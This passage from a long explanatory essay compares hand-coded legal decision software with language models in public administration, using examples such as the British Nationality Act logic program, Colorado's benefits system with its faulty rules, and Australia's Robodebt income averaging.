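# Lessons from rule-based legal decision systems for deploying language models in public administration

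## Rule-based legal decision systems and language models

A rule-based legal decision system is software that applies legal rules that people have coded one by one. Governments have used these systems for decades to work out benefits, taxes, fines and student grants, mostly in offices that handle many thousands of similar cases. Some only advise an official. Others make automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal effect that software makes in whole or in substantial part.

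Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, and it produces its answer word by word. It can read a statute and a claimant's letter and write a decision, but unlike a rule-based system, it has no separate list of the legal rules it applies. Public agencies have begun to use language models too, and experience with rule-based systems is the closest they have to a track record. How much of that experience applies to language models depends on how each kind of system gets from a claim to an answer.

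### A benefit with three rules

Suppose a city pays a monthly heating grant under three rules:

1. The claimant must live in the city on the first day of the month.
2. The household's income for the month must not exceed 1,400 euros for one person, plus 500 euros for each further member.
3. Nobody who lives in a state-funded care home on that day can receive the grant.

Mara claims the grant for March. She lives in the city with her two children, and the household's income is 2,250 euros. A programmer has coded the three rules, and the program checks them in turn and prints this:

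```
Grant for Mara, March: YES
  rule 1  lives in city on 1 March: yes   (population register)
  rule 2  income 2,250 <= limit 2,400: yes
            household of 3                (population register)
            limit = 1,400 + 2 x 500
            income 2,250                  (tax record)
  rule 3  in care home on 1 March: no     (no record found)
```

The lines under the result are a trace, a record of the rules and facts that led to it. If the register had missed one of the children, the limit would have been 1,900 euros and the program would have refused the grant. The trace would have shown "household of 2", and Mara could have disputed this with a birth certificate.

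The last line of the trace shows that the program found no care-home record for Mara, but this does not establish that she lives at home. The program still needs an answer, and a common convention is to treat whatever it cannot establish as false. This helps claimants under rule 3, where a missing record means no disqualification, but hurts them under rule 1. If the city lost Mara's registration when she moved, the program would treat "lives in city" as false and she would lose a grant the law gives her. If the program read a missing income figure as zero, a rich household would pass the income test.

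OpenFisca, a free tool for coding tax and benefit rules, has the same convention built in. According to its manual page *Introducing an input variable*, a yes-or-no entry that nobody has filled in becomes "false" and an empty number becomes 0, unless the programmer sets another default. The manual gives the example of French citizenship, which the programmer presumes to be true. So somebody has to choose, for each entry, who benefits when information is missing. A program can also stop and pass the case to an official when a record is missing, though this causes delay.

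### The British Nationality Act as a program

In the summer of 1983, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of logical statements of the form "A if B and C" (*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, 1986). The act was controversial and had introduced several new classes of citizenship. Section 1(1) gives citizenship to a person born in the United Kingdom after the act took effect if, at the time of birth, either parent is a citizen or settled there. The coded rule follows the section closely: x is a citizen if x was born in the United Kingdom on some date y, y is not earlier than the act's first day in force, and x has a parent who qualified on date y.

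The program works backwards from the conclusion. It takes the conditions one at a time and breaks each into smaller conditions until it reaches a fact it can look up or request from the user. In the published example, the user wants to know whether Peter, born on 3 May 1983, is a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts for his place of birth, then for his father's name and history. At any prompt, the user can type "why" to see the rule that made the question necessary. The answer names the section under which Peter qualifies, and the user can then type "how" to follow the deduction step by step.

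Sadri, then a student, coded about 50 of the act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. By December 1983, about 150 rules on acquiring citizenship ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The group estimated that the complete act would take about 500 rules.

Some of the act's terms, such as "good character" and "reasonable excuse", are open-textured, meaning that applying them needs judgement. The group let the program assume that such terms applied and attach them to the answer as conditions, so that Peter is a citizen *if* he is of good character. They treated discretion, an official's legal power to choose between outcomes in the light of the individual case, in a similar way. Where the Secretary of State could extend a time limit in special circumstances, they wrote one rule for the normal case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State decides to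 extend it. Both methods marked where judgement was needed and left it to a person. A later legal assessment, COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022), points out that only courts and tribunals can settle what vague terms mean, so an answer that rests on the user's own reading may be wrong in law even though every step of the deduction is valid.

The convention about missing facts caused the most instructive problem. Under section 1(2), a newborn found abandoned in the country counts as born there to a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that the infant has a qualifying parent, so under the convention it infers that the infant has none. That inference then counts as showing the contrary, and the infant is denied citizenship, which is the opposite of the act's purpose.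 Sergot and colleagues noticed this and rewrote the rule so that an abandoned newborn whose parents are unknown gets citizenship. The coded rule was a few lines long, and anyone could compare it with the section it came from.

The exercise also found an omission in the act. If the parents are later found and neither qualified, the infant's citizenship ought to lapse, but the act doesn't provide for this. The group thought coded rules could help people draft laws as well as apply them. This idea has since returned under the name "rules as code", which means publishing an official, executable version of legal rules.

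They never meant their program to become a working system, and they tested it on only a limited number of real and invented people. They had chosen a fairly self-contained act that no court had yet interpreted in 1983, and they stressed that they had not tackled the much harder problem of simulating legal reasoning.

### From the laboratory to the benefit office

Supplementary Benefit, then Britain's safety-net welfare benefit, was a harder test. It was the focus of a five-year "demonstrator" project under the Alvey programme, a government scheme for research in information technology. The computer firms ICL and Logica worked with three universities on two systems, neither meant for live use. One was designed to help clerks assess claims, and the other to tell claimants what they might be owed.

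The Imperial group, one of the partners, coded the benefit's legislation in a parallel project. In *Logic Programming for Large Scale Applications in Law*, Bench-Capon, Robinson and colleagues report that two people new to such work covered about 90% of the relevant law in roughly two months, using about 450 clauses. They add that such figures are "largely meaningless", partly because, without a lawyer on hand, they may have missed problems.

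One problem the programmers did notice concerned full-time work. A regulation counted a claimant as working full-time at 35 hours a week, subject to exceptions. One exception covered certain self-employed people who were "working within the meaning of" that same regulation. If this is coded literally, each definition depends on the other and the program loops forever. Removing the loop by logic alone leaves an exception that nobody can satisfy. The programmers ended up giving the phrase different meanings in two places, so they were interpreting the law without the authority to do so.

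Another part of the demonstrator was for the officials who design benefits. In *Support for Policy Makers*, Bench-Capon (1987) built a model of about 130 rules for trying out changes to the law. Its rule for the ordinary rate of Supplementary Benefit is much like the one for Mara's grant, with tests for age, residence, capital and income. It also excludes any woman living with a partner, in a line that anyone reading the code can see. Bench-Capon insisted that the software could at most work out the consequences of a change, and that a person had to answer for whether they were acceptable.

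The systems that came to decide millions of benefit claims developed mostly from ordinary office data processing, rather than from expert systems, as rule-based programs of this kind were called. A minister told Parliament that expert systems were "not yet so widespread" in the benefits department (Hansard, the parliamentary record, 1985). Meanwhile, the department was planning mainframe computers linked to screens in every local office, another minister explained (Hansard, 1986). A later estimate in Hansard put the cost at £2.64 billion. Some expert systems did go into service. Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs commissioned one for compensation claims in 1992, and Burgess, Cremen and colleagues, who built it, call it a success in *CCPS* (1994).

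The Netherlands is the clearest example of how widely these systems have been used since then. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decided 77% of child benefit cases there in 2014 and decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. The systems are also linked. Registering a birth starts a child benefit application, and the child benefit decision then starts an application for a means-tested supplement. A wrong entry at the start can therefore affect later decisions before a person sees it.

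### Discretion moves to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) examines how this affected officials. It starts from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals with citizens face to face and has considerable freedom in deciding their cases. Officials once handled Dutch student grants this way. They knew many of the students and estimated the income of shopkeeper parents who kept poor accounts. They also gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. A head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could also pay for an education.

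Computers were introduced in the mid-1960s, at first to store data and print letters. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept the computer's proposed decision or override it with a different one. After a new act in 1986, clerks just keyed in the forms, and a person assessed a case only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. In a system-level bureaucracy the clerks disappear as well, and the remaining staff build or manage the system, or handle questions and complaints.

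Bovens and Zouridis argue that automation moves discretion to the people who design the software. These designers decide once, for everybody, what a vague term means and which databases to connect. The designers of the student grant system coded the rules on travel expenses according to an interpretation that an administrative court later rejected. Automation has removed the bias of street-level officials but made decisions more rigid. A Dutch driver who could prove that a traffic sign was missing might once have got a smaller fine, but the law no longer allows this under the automated system that began in 1990. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to review how law is translated into software. They also wanted hardship clauses for cases the rules do not fit, and decision trees open to the public.

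Other researchers doubt that the discretion moved so completely. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff still have room to interpret and that the software only hides this. In Mara's case, an official who decides whether a child away at boarding school still belongs to the household decides the grant, whatever the code does next. Both accounts can be true of the same office. In both, the trace is incomplete because it starts only after someone has decided what the rules mean and what the facts of the case are.

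### The same claim in a language model

The official can also give Mara's claim to a language model by pasting the three rules, her letter and an instruction to decide the claim into one text, the prompt. The software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. It combines these with the model's weights, typically billions of numbers set during training, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

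The software usually picks each token partly by chance, which is called sampling. Suppose the answer so far reads "the limit for this household is", and the model gives 97% to a continuation that ends in 2,400 and 2% to one that ends in 1,900. (The figures are invented, and a current model would probably do better on such a simple claim.) In about two runs out of a hundred, the text continues from 1,900, and the letter may well end in a refusal. An operator can set the software to always take the most likely token, which removes most of the variation between runs on an identical prompt. But two claimants in the same position will describe it in different words, so their prompts will not be identical.

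During training, software adjusts the language model's weights in very small steps so that the model gets better at predicting the next token in a very wide range of text. No line in the model corresponds to rule 2, and no weight stands for the 1,400 euros. The rule does appear in the prompt, where it makes some continuations more likely than others, but nothing forces the model to follow it. If Mara's program has the wrong limit, correcting one line fixes every later case. To correct a language model, the agency can reword the prompt or have the model trained further, and it must then test whether the change worked.

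If an official asks a language model to explain a decision, the model generates the explanation the same way it generated the decision. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* that such text is not guaranteed to reflect the actual basis of the decision. A reader can still check the explanation as a legal argument, against the rules and the file, but cannot treat it as a record of how the model reached the decision.

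The language model's one large advantage is that it can work directly from what people write. If Mara writes that her eldest moved back in with her in February, the rule-based program can do nothing with the sentence until somebody enters a new household size.

Rystrøm and colleagues sort the systems that governments call "AI" into five classes. They separate classes only where a technical difference changes what citizens, officials or auditors can do.

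| Class | What sets it apart | Example from Rystrøm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write the decision rules | Benefit eligibility platforms in Florida, Texas and California |
| Glass-box | The rules come from data, and experts can still inspect them | A Pennsylvania county's score for the risk of child abuse or neglect |
| Black-box | The learned logic resists inspection even by experts | Amazon's abandoned tool for screening résumés |
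| General-purpose | Broad training first, then use for many tasks | New York City's chatbot for business owners |
| Agentic | The system acts on its surroundings over many steps | Estonia's planned Bürokratt assistant |

Rule-based systems are the hand-coded class. A language model is a general-purpose system, and becomes agentic once it can act by itself, for example by querying registers and filing forms. General-purpose systems are a subset of the black-box class and are even harder to inspect, because an outside company has usually trained them and the agency can examine neither the training process nor the data. Hand-coded systems can also be unclear. Thousands of interlocking rules can be too complex for anyone to follow, and a rule about months out of work can look neutral but penalise women who took maternity leave.

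Mixing up the classes of system is common. Rystrøm and colleagues sampled 91 much-cited papers on AI in government and found that in 31% the researchers motivated their work with one kind of system but studied another, and in 41% they drew conclusions broader than their system could support. Applying lessons from benefit software to chatbots carries the same risk.

### Three tests, and a lopsided record

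Three tests make the comparison more exact. One is contestability, the practical ability of an affected person to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute it and have it corrected. A trace of how the system reached its decision helps only if that person receives it and can read it. At Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, the software that calculated debts produced print-outs full of acronyms, because its designers had built it for staff entering data. Carney (2023), in *The Automated Welfare State*, notes that even members of the appeals tribunal had to decipher them.

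Error detection means finding out that a system gives wrong results, and for whom. If the programmer of the heating grant enters an income limit of 1,300 euros instead of 1,400, every household with an income between those amounts is refused. This is a systematic error, which affects every case of the same kind in the same way. It does widespread damage, but a single well-chosen test case exposes it, and a database search can find the people affected. A language model that misreads the household in one letter and gets it right in the next makes a scattered error, which appears in some cases but not in other legally similar ones. Finding one such mistake does little to help the agency find the others. Language models can also make systematic errors, for instance when the prompt contains an outdated limit.

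Accountability requires that an identifiable body or official answer for a decision, and that someone can make them correct it. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that hand-coded systems already make it less clear who is accountable. With general-purpose systems, responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the company that hosts it and the agency that uses it.

The best-known rule-based systems did badly on all three tests. The most notorious is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised unlawful debts against benefit recipients. These cases are well known because courts and inquiries examined them closely, whereas a system that pays the right amount every fortnight attracts no inquiry. Carney, a severe critic of Robodebt, argues that automation itself was not the problem, and that the early digitisation of Australian social security provided "guide-rails" against the more egregious errors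 while the agency was losing staff and experience. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated assistance to administrative decision making* (2007) likewise credits technology with making administration better and more accountable, though it also reports spikes in complaints when agencies introduced new systems.

Both are informed judgements with no error rate to support them. A 2000 study by Groothuis and Svensson, which Bovens and Zouridis cite, comes closer to a measurement. Groothuis and Svensson found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly where an expert system supported them fully. Most errors arose where the system covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily for the rest.

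## Translating statutes into executable rules

The three rules of the heating grant were easy to code because almost every term in them was a number, a date or an entry in a register. If the city added a fourth rule raising the grant by 30 euros a month "for each child living with the applicant", the programmer would have to decide what "living with" means before the program could pay anyone.

### From a phrase to a test

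The first step is to choose which text to code. Officials may know the law mainly through manuals rather than the regulation itself. Bench-Capon and Coenen observed in *Isomorphism and Legal Knowledge Based Systems* (1992) that British social security adjudicators often thought in terms of their department's manuals. If programmers code from a manual, they also copy any mistakes it contains.

Asking an experienced official is riskier still. *Hierarchical formalizations* (Routen and Bench-Capon, 1991) gives the example of an old British pension for people who were over pensionable age (65 for men, 60 for women) on 5 July 1948. In August 1978 an expert might have said, correctly, that men over 95 and women over 90 could have it. A program using those ages would have been wrong within a year, because the pension depends on date of birth and so the qualifying ages rise every year.

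Next, the programmer splits the phrase into conditions. Somebody must be a child, the child must live at some address, and the applicant must live there too. Each condition needs a date or a period, and a source for the facts. "Child" may have a definition elsewhere in the regulation, but "living with" probably has none. Here are two ways to code it:

```
ADDRESS READING
  child lives with applicant in a month if
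    both have the same registered address
    on the 1st of that month

NIGHTS READING
  child lives with applicant in a month if
    the child spent more than half the nights
    of the previous month at the applicant's home
```

Ana and Tomas have separated, and both claim the grant for April. Their son Leo is registered at Tomas's flat but spent 18 of the 31 nights in March at Ana's. Tomas gets the 30 euros if the rule uses the registered address, and Ana gets them if it uses the number of nights. A lawyer could defend either reading. The address is easy to check and hard to fake, while counting nights is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words and to the purpose of a heating grant.

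The nights reading requires another choice. If Leo spends 15 of April's 30 nights with each parent, neither parent would get the payment for May under "more than half", and both would get it under "at least half". The council may never have thought about this. Officials working on paper could leave the question open until such a family applied, but the programmer has to choose one comparison when writing the rule.

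Words like "and" and "or" cause similar trouble. If a grant is for people who are "over 70 or disabled and on a low income", a rich 75-year-old gets it if the income condition applies only to disabled people, but not if it applies to both groups. The placement of brackets in the coded rule determines which reading is used.

The programmer then has to put rules and exceptions in order. Routen and Bench-Capon take an example from Britain's Housing Act 1985, which gives "secure" tenants stronger rights. Section 79(1) makes a tenancy secure if the landlord and the tenant each meet a condition. Section 79(2) subjects this to exceptions in other parts of the act, including one for long tenancies. A programmer can combine the conditions and exceptions into one large rule, under which a tenancy is secure if the landlord condition holds, the tenant condition holds, the tenancy is not long, and so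 on. The rule will give the right answers, but it draws on so many parts of the act that nobody can check it against any single section.

The alternative is to code the general rule as it stands, code each exception separately, and state which takes precedence. Some programming languages support this with *defeasible* logic, in which a rule's conclusion holds unless a higher-ranked rule contradicts it. If two rules conflict and nobody has ranked them, the program draws no conclusion.

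The last step is testing. Bench-Capon and Coenen recommend designing each test case to exercise a particular part of the rules, so that a failure points to the faulty part. But every test needs an expected answer, which depends on how the person supplying it reads the law. If the programmer who chose the address reading also writes the tests, the program will pass all of them. Leo's case exposes the problem only if someone else, preferably a lawyer, works out who should get the money without looking at the code.

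### Isomorphism

Bench-Capon and Coenen's main recommendation is *isomorphism*, by which they mean a clear correspondence between the pieces of the legal text and the pieces of the program. One section may become several coded rules, but a single coded rule must never combine material from several sections, as the large rule for secure tenancies does. They also recommend writing an intermediate version in a formal language close to the wording of the law, then using software to convert it into a form that runs. The intermediate version records how the programmer has resolved each structural ambiguity.

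They expected two main benefits. A legal expert could check the code one section at a time without understanding the whole program, and when a section changed, the maintainers could find and replace only the code that came from it. In the pension example, a programmer might copy the ages 65 and 60 into the pension rule instead of referring to the section that defines pensionable age. If Parliament then changed the definition, the pension rule would keep the old ages, and nothing in the program would show that they were out of date.

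Bench-Capon and Coenen's own project, a system for compensation claims against British Coal, had to handle as many as about 100 changes a year, including court judgments, new regulations and shifts in medical opinion. Three developers, two of them new to legal systems, built a pilot in six person-months. Bench-Capon and Coenen found this encouraging but said that one case proves nothing and that only extensive trials could settle whether the benefits were real.

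Marek Sergot, who worked on the British Nationality Act project, objected that repeated amendment often leaves legislation in a mess, and that code with the same structure will be a mess too. Bench-Capon and Coenen replied that Parliament will amend the messy text as it stands, and that the experts who check the code know the law in that form. This is a good answer for the people who maintain the program, but it helps claimants less, because an explanation that follows a tangled act may be almost unreadable.

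Isomorphism remains an ideal. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) describes M++, a language for the French tax code whose designers wanted programs to follow the law "section by section, clause by clause". Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, report that people long treated coding as a largely isomorphic exercise, achieved by literal translation, but that researchers now question this approach. One problem is that isomorphism doesn't determine which reading of a rule is correct. In the heating grant example, the address reading and the nights reading can both sit beside the same line of the regulation, and they match its structure equally well.

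### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, who moved from computer science to a law school in the 1980s, was the fiercest critic of the Imperial College group. In *The rise and fall of the legal expert system*, Leith (2010) revisits the dispute, using the coded rule on citizenship by birth as his example. He argues that judges interpret legislation in a social context, and that the programmers "gutted" the legislation by treating it as a procedure that leads from facts to conclusions. He blames a simplistic view of law as a set of rules, which he says was common in law schools at the time and made lawyers too receptive to legal expert systems.

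When a benefit office translates a statute into code, it risks fixing one contestable interpretation of the law. For example, if someone has chosen an interpretation based on address, an applicant refused under it receives a decision that looks like a simple calculation, even though it depends on that choice.

Leith also holds that the systems failed in practice. He writes that any supposedly working legal expert system turns out, when examined, to be unused, oversold and not much different from "a list of boxes to tick". This criticism is fair to many of the prototypes but less damaging to benefit software, much of which is a list of boxes to tick yet decides millions of cases.

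In reply to the main charge against the programmers, Routen and Bench-Capon wrote that they knew of nobody who thought deduction from coded rules was a complete model of legal reasoning. Sergot himself described the aim as coding "some chosen unambiguous interpretation" of the sources. In *Spreadsheets for Legal Reasoning*, Morris (2020) bases his defence of legal programming on the view that the code represents an interpretation of the law, and that nobody should present it as the law's correct meaning.

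On this view, the city should publish the address reading next to the phrase it interprets, state that the reading is its own choice, and give its reasons. Ana's lawyer could then argue for the nights reading and show exactly which line would have to change. Coding might even help her, because it makes explicit a choice that a vague phrase hides. Layman Allen pioneered the translation of statutes into logic in the 1950s to expose such ambiguities, for example whether a drafter who wrote "if" also meant "only if".

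The reply works only if people can see the code, somebody has the power and the will to change it, and the code is at least a defensible reading of the law. In Colorado, the code often did not meet the last condition.

### Colorado's 900 wrong rules

In September 2004 Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System to decide claims for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state's own programmers coded the policy into "decision tables", and the contractor EDS built the engine that applied them. Citron (2008), a legal scholar, counted more than 900 incorrect rules in the tables between the launch and April 2007. Some of her examples:

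| What the system did | What the law provided |
|---|---|
| Denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer whose income or assets were above a limit | Neither federal nor state law authorised the limits |
| Denied Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | Federal law did not allow this ground for refusal |
| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | A drug conviction disqualified someone only if the court had found misuse of food stamps |
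| Ignored telephone bills when working out food stamps | Telephone charges counted as an expense |
| Gave food stamps to students who worked less than 20 hours a week | Federal law excluded these students |

In each of these cases, the code contradicted a clear legal answer, whereas Leo's case was a close call. The system even included a question for food stamp applicants about whether they were "beggars", a word that appears in no relevant legal text.

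Citron argues that programmers introduce errors because they interpret policy as they code it, often don't know it well, and prefer yes-or-no questions. For example, unemployed adults without children could get food stamps for only three months, but the rule had six exceptions, which referred to further exceptions. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Officials can also introduce errors if programmers automate an unofficial office practice.

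About 2.9% of the state's food stamp decisions were wrong before the launch, and 7.4% were wrong in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and in 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. Citron attributes many of the system's errors to badly translated rules, but these percentages also include other kinds of mistake.

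Citron could count the wrong rules because the rules were explicit. She used the state's release notes, which recorded corrections to the decision tables from 2004 to 2007. Explicit rules make errors easier to detect, but this helped claimants little at the time because they could not readily tell whether a refusal came from a wrong rule or from wrong facts about them. A newspaper reported the problem affecting cancer patients in May 2005, and the state corrected the rule in March 2007. Caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around such errors while they waited for fixes.

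Some mistranslations occur in the application form rather than in the decision tables. In 2005 Florida's online benefits form made people choose their status from a menu that had no entry for a relative claiming on a child's behalf. State law allowed such claims, but there was no other way to apply, and caseworkers could not overrule the form. Checking the coded rules against the statute would not have revealed the error, because the program never applied those rules to these families.

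Colorado still uses its system in 2026. According to the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026), a caseworker might have to go through 80 screens to process a moderately complex application. Independent assessments in 2025 found "spaghetti code", with parts so dependent on one another that even small changes were risky and expensive. The state has decided to replace the system, at an estimated cost of 140 to 190 million dollars over three to four years.

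### When several people code the same law

Colorado could be dismissed as a case of programmers who did not know the law. Two experiments suggest that the problem goes deeper.

In late 2020, an Australian research team had three legally trained research assistants code parts of the country's Copyright Act in a language based on defeasible logic. They worked separately for up to seven and a half hours in each of two weeks. In the first week they coded the exceptions for research, criticism, parody and news reporting. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on the key terms and then each coded a different set of provisions alone.

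The team measured how far the three versions overlapped, on average, between pairs of coders:

| | Week 1 | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Same terms | 4% | 58% |
| Same rules | 0% | 1% |
| Same terms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Same rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

"Tidying" meant standardising names and tenses and repairing rules that would not run. The low agreement figures overstate how much the coders disagreed about the law, because the comparison matched the wording of rules rather than their meaning. For example, it treated "if A or B, then C" as different from the pair "if A, then C; if B, then C", although they mean the same thing. The improvement is only suggestive, because there were three coders and they worked on different provisions each week.

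Some of the differences did matter in law. One coder split "research or study" into two conditions and another treated it as one, although an Australian court had considered the two words separately. The act also lists matters to which "regard shall be had" when judging whether a use is fair. One coder entered these as ordinary facts, which leaves out the duty to consider them.

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with a simpler task. They gave 15 teams an extract from the US Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to build a tool that tells people whether the extract applies to their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student.

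The extract lists three kinds of debt that usually survive bankruptcy: debts from fraud, child support or alimony, and student loans. A correct tool has to consider each debt separately, and no court disputes this. Only two of the 15 tools did so, one from each type of team. Some stopped asking questions once the user mentioned child support, so a user who also had a student loan never learned about possible relief from it. Several teams of computer scientists read the law as forgiving the debts of fraudsters who took out a student loan. One pair noticed that this "doesn't seem right" but kept to what they thought the text said.

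The experiment had too few teams to rule out that a legal expert helps a little, but it does show how that help gets lost. Most of the law students wrote an outline or drew a flowchart for their partners, and these often left out what should happen when somebody had several debts. The programmers then treated these documents as final and resisted spoken corrections. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student learned how the code was organised and ended up writing instructions that were almost code.

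The extract also contains an open-textured term, since a court can cancel a student loan if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Six of the nine computer science teams asked users whether they faced undue hardship, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one left the exception out. The law students knew that the courts had developed standards for the term, but they tightened these to make them easier to code. Many replaced a "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although judges have cancelled the loans of people who live above it. One mixed team refused to code the term and told users to see a lawyer.

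Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists said court clerks could use their tool to decide real cases, but none of the six law students said so.

Escher and colleagues warn against applying these results to large professional projects, which have far more time and experience. The teams in the experiment were closer to those at a small charity or a weekend hackathon. But the experiment undermines the common advice to automate only clear law and leave the vague parts to people, because 13 of the 15 teams got the clear part wrong and most did not notice.

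### Publishing official code

If every agency and contractor translates the same law into code separately, they will produce different versions, many of them wrong. *Rules as code* is meant to reduce this duplication. *Benefit Eligibility Rules as Code* (Kennan and Soka, 2022) describes how US states, local governments and charities each interpret federal benefit rules for their own software. It proposes that the federal government publish the eligibility rules as code alongside the legal text and let states adapt them. One shared version would be easier to inspect than fifty, but a mistake in it would reach every state that used it.

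New Zealand tried a more ambitious approach in 2018, in a three-week project called Better Rules. Policy staff, legal drafters and programmers worked together on two existing acts, one on local property tax rebates and one on holiday pay. They first agreed on the concepts and steps of each decision, then wrote both text and code from this shared model. The hope was that programmers would notice ambiguities, such as whether a rule meant "more than half" or "at least half", while drafters could still change the law. In 2020 the OECD promoted the idea to other governments in a report called *Cracking the Code*.

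France has made the most progress with tools for translating statutes into code. OpenFisca, the free program whose default values were discussed earlier, lets programmers attach a legal reference to each formula. The French government used it for a website that estimated which benefits a visitor could claim. Such an estimate has no legal effect, so a mistake may mislead visitors but does not itself deny them a benefit.

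Catala, a programming language that French researchers introduced in 2021, is designed for laws that state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in others. Lawyers and programmers work together to write each piece of code under the article it translates, so they can code each exception where it appears in the law. An exception that applies replaces the general rule. If two exceptions apply and neither has been given priority, the program stops with an error instead of choosing one, and the error may point to a real gap in the law. When the researchers coded French family benefits this way, they found a mistake in the official software.

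Writing law as code can also reveal oddities in the law, as the missing provision in the British Nationality Act showed. Morris coded parts of Canadian copyright law to see whether a program could have predicted a surprising 2007 Supreme Court decision, in which Kraft's Canadian company failed to stop another firm from importing chocolate. The program generated many possible situations and found three that led to the same result, one of which matched the real case. This is weaker evidence than finding an unknown flaw, because Morris knew what to look for, though the program also found two situations besides the one that reached the court.

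Code that implements a statute is not itself law, so a court can reject the interpretation behind it even if an agency calls the code official. Australian courts rule only on actual disputes, so a coding team there cannot have a court approve its interpretation in advance. These limits apply whether a programmer or a language model drafted the code.

If Ana appealed and a court adopted the nights reading, the city could correct the program in an afternoon. Paying the other parents it had wrongly refused would be much harder, because the city would have no record of where their children slept. The address reading didn't require that information.

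## Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS: data in place of the facts the law required

Australian law based benefits on what a person had earned in each fortnight. Under Robodebt, which began in 2015, the government instead used tax records of earnings over a longer period, often a whole year, and software converted them into fortnightly figures. Michigan had started doing much the same with unemployment benefits in 2013, and its MiDAS software also inferred fraud.

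### How Robodebt produced a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and went back over benefits paid since 2010. People on Australian benefits reported their earnings to Centrelink every fortnight, and Centrelink paid them less as their earnings rose. Some reported too little, and the scheme was meant to find these overpayments and recover them. The Federal Court judge Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, described how it worked:

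1. The software took the person's employment income from tax office records.
2. It spread that income evenly over the fortnights of the period, a method known as *income averaging*.
3. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported, the system sent a letter telling them to confirm or update their income by a deadline.
4. If they did not reply, or sent too little evidence, the software assumed that they had earned the average in every fortnight.
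5. It recalculated the benefit on that assumption and sent a second letter demanding the difference.
6. If they did not pay, the government could take the money from their tax refund or bank account, sue them or add a penalty.

Here is a simplified example. Nina does casual work for one employer, which reports to the tax office that she earned 13,000 dollars over the year. She earned all of it in 13 fortnights, at 1,000 dollars each. In the other 13 fortnights she had no work, claimed a benefit and truthfully reported earning nothing. Suppose that a person on this benefit can earn 100 dollars a fortnight freely and then loses 50 cents for every further dollar. The software would calculate:

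```
Income on tax record                    13,000
Average over 26 fortnights                 500
Above the free area of 100                 400
Benefit overpaid per fortnight (50%)       200
Debt for 13 fortnights on benefit        2,600
```

Nina owes nothing. The tax record and all her reports are correct, but averaging assigns half her wages to fortnights when she earned none.

The method can also miss money that somebody does owe. Suppose that Paul and Sam also earned 13,000 dollars, spent 13 fortnights on the benefit and reported no earnings. Paul earned 500 dollars in every fortnight of the year, and Sam worked only while on the benefit. If the full benefit is at least 450 dollars a fortnight, the results are:

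| | Earned per fortnight on benefit | Really overpaid | Debt by averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 0 | 0 | 2,600 |
| Paul | 500 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Sam | 1,000 | 5,850 | 2,600 |

The annual figure is the same for all three, so no calculation based on it alone can tell them apart.

### Why the debts were unlawful

Since July 2010, Australian law had required Centrelink to apply the income test fortnight by fortnight. To claim that Nina owed money, the government needed evidence of what she had earned in the fortnights when she received the benefit. An average over a longer period is not evidence of that. In the 2019 case *Amato*, the government accepted a court declaration that an average like this could not satisfy a decision-maker that the debt existed.

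The declarations Murphy made in 2021 cover only decisions in which the government relied solely on averaged tax data and had no other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady income. If Paul's contract showed a fixed wage, it might therefore have justified using an average for him.

The letters also reversed the *burden of proof*. Normally, whoever claims a debt has to prove it, but under Robodebt a recipient who could not disprove the average became a debtor. Murphy noted that people often had great difficulty finding payslips and bank statements from several years earlier. The department had legal powers to demand payroll records from employers, but using them would have taken staff time, which the scheme was designed to save. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts the reversed burden among the scheme's illegalities,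 along with the averaging and the failure to apply the correct standard of proof.

Robodebt treated a missing reply as proof that the average income figure was right, much as the heating grant program treated a missing record as "no". These defaults nearly always worked against the people with the least access to the records.

A debt could be unlawful even if the person had been overpaid. The government argued in court that at least four of the six people leading the class action had been overpaid, and people like Paul and Sam certainly would have been. But the government could not lawfully claim any debt that relied on averaging alone.

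Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people and had collected about 751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney, citing the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, reports 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, totalling 1.751 billion dollars. The totals are close, but the numbers of people differ by more than 90,000.

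### A faulty premise, faithfully automated

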